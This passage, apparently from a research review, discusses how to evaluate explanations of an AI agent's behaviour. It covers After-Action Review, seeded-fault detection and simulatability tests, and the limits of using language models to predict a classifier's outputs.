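A procedure for using explanations may matter as much as the explanations themselves. In After-Action Review for AI, users assess each of an agent's decisions by writing down what happened, why it probably happened and what should change. In earlier studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts, and some used explanations of the agent's predictions to show that those predictions were false.

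Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, then compared people who followed the procedure with people who did not. Those who followed it had significantly better recall (the share of real faults they found, also called the hit rate) and precision (the share of their reports that were about real faults). People who only become more suspicious find more faults but also report more things that are not faults, so their precision falls. The improvement in both measures suggests that the procedure made people more discerning.

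This fits Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that people who check often fail to check the right thing. When a soccer replay pauses before a decision, the software could ask what the avatar should do and why, as well as what it will do. A player who answers "stay close to my teammate" has stated the missing condition before the avatar runs to the goal. These questions take time, and a player who has to answer them at every pass may stop answering carefully.

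The larger and better controlled experiment supports the view that explanations persuade people, but its explanations gave people little to check. Whether a diagram or narration helps should therefore depend on the fault. When a branch is missing, a diagram gives the player something definite to compare with the tactic, so it should raise hits without causing many false alarms. When a constraint is missing, narration that only repeats the player's instruction could lower hits. A test that reported only one average for all five kinds of fault might show no effect, because the gains and losses would cancel out.

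### Predicting behaviour instead of judging it

Seeded-fault tests take a lot of work, so many researchers instead show people an explanation and ask them to predict what the program will do in new situations. The accuracy of these predictions is called simulatability, and Tambwekar and Gombolay measured it in their highway experiment. It is simpler to measure because researchers don't need to know what anyone intended the program to do, and each prediction is either right or wrong.

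But a user can score high and still miss a fault. Suppose the avatar behaves as the player intended in 19 runs out of 20 and runs to the wrong place in the other. A player who ignores the explanation and always predicts the intended behaviour will be right 95% of the time but will miss the fault. If the program departs from the player's intention in half of the test situations, this player's score drops to 50%, which leaves room for a useful explanation to raise it.

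A player could also learn to predict a fault without objecting to it. After seeing the avatar run towards the goal several times, they may expect it and regard it as part of the tactic. Predicting requires a correct idea of what the program does, but detecting a fault also requires comparing that idea with what the player wanted. A prediction test therefore works better as a supplement, for instance to check whether players who missed a fault had misread the diagram.

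To save even more effort, some researchers have language models make the predictions instead of people. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined this method with programs that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by whether the person is a dentist, physician or surgeon. The language model had to predict which category the program would choose. The program had misclassified half of the test texts, so a language model that always named the true category would score 50%.

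On several sets of texts, language models scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the category names, with no explanations or examples of the program's choices. A model has to predict at least 40% of the program's mistakes to reach 70%, so these models were apparently making many of the same mistakes themselves. With explanations, most models' scores rose only slightly. A researcher who saw only the final score might credit the explanations for predictions the model could make without them.

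Researchers can prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues then tried an explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label. It beat every real explanation in the comparison, though it gave no information about how the program makes its choices. They recommend including this explanation in every such test, using several language models, and testing more of the cases that the program gets wrong.

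A language model standing in for a soccer player would have similar shortcuts, because it could predict most passes and shots from general knowledge of soccer without using the diagram. It would also read every label with the same attention, so it could not show whether a person would get lost among 30 nodes or stop listening to the narration. Testers could still use such a model to reject bad explanations with little effort, for example by showing that a description lacks the information needed to predict where the avatar will run.

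To detect faults, the model would also need a statement of what the player wanted. The researchers could supply one for a tactic they had chosen themselves. But the player whose program lacked the condition about the teammate never stated that condition, so a model working from what the player said would mark the faulty program as correct.
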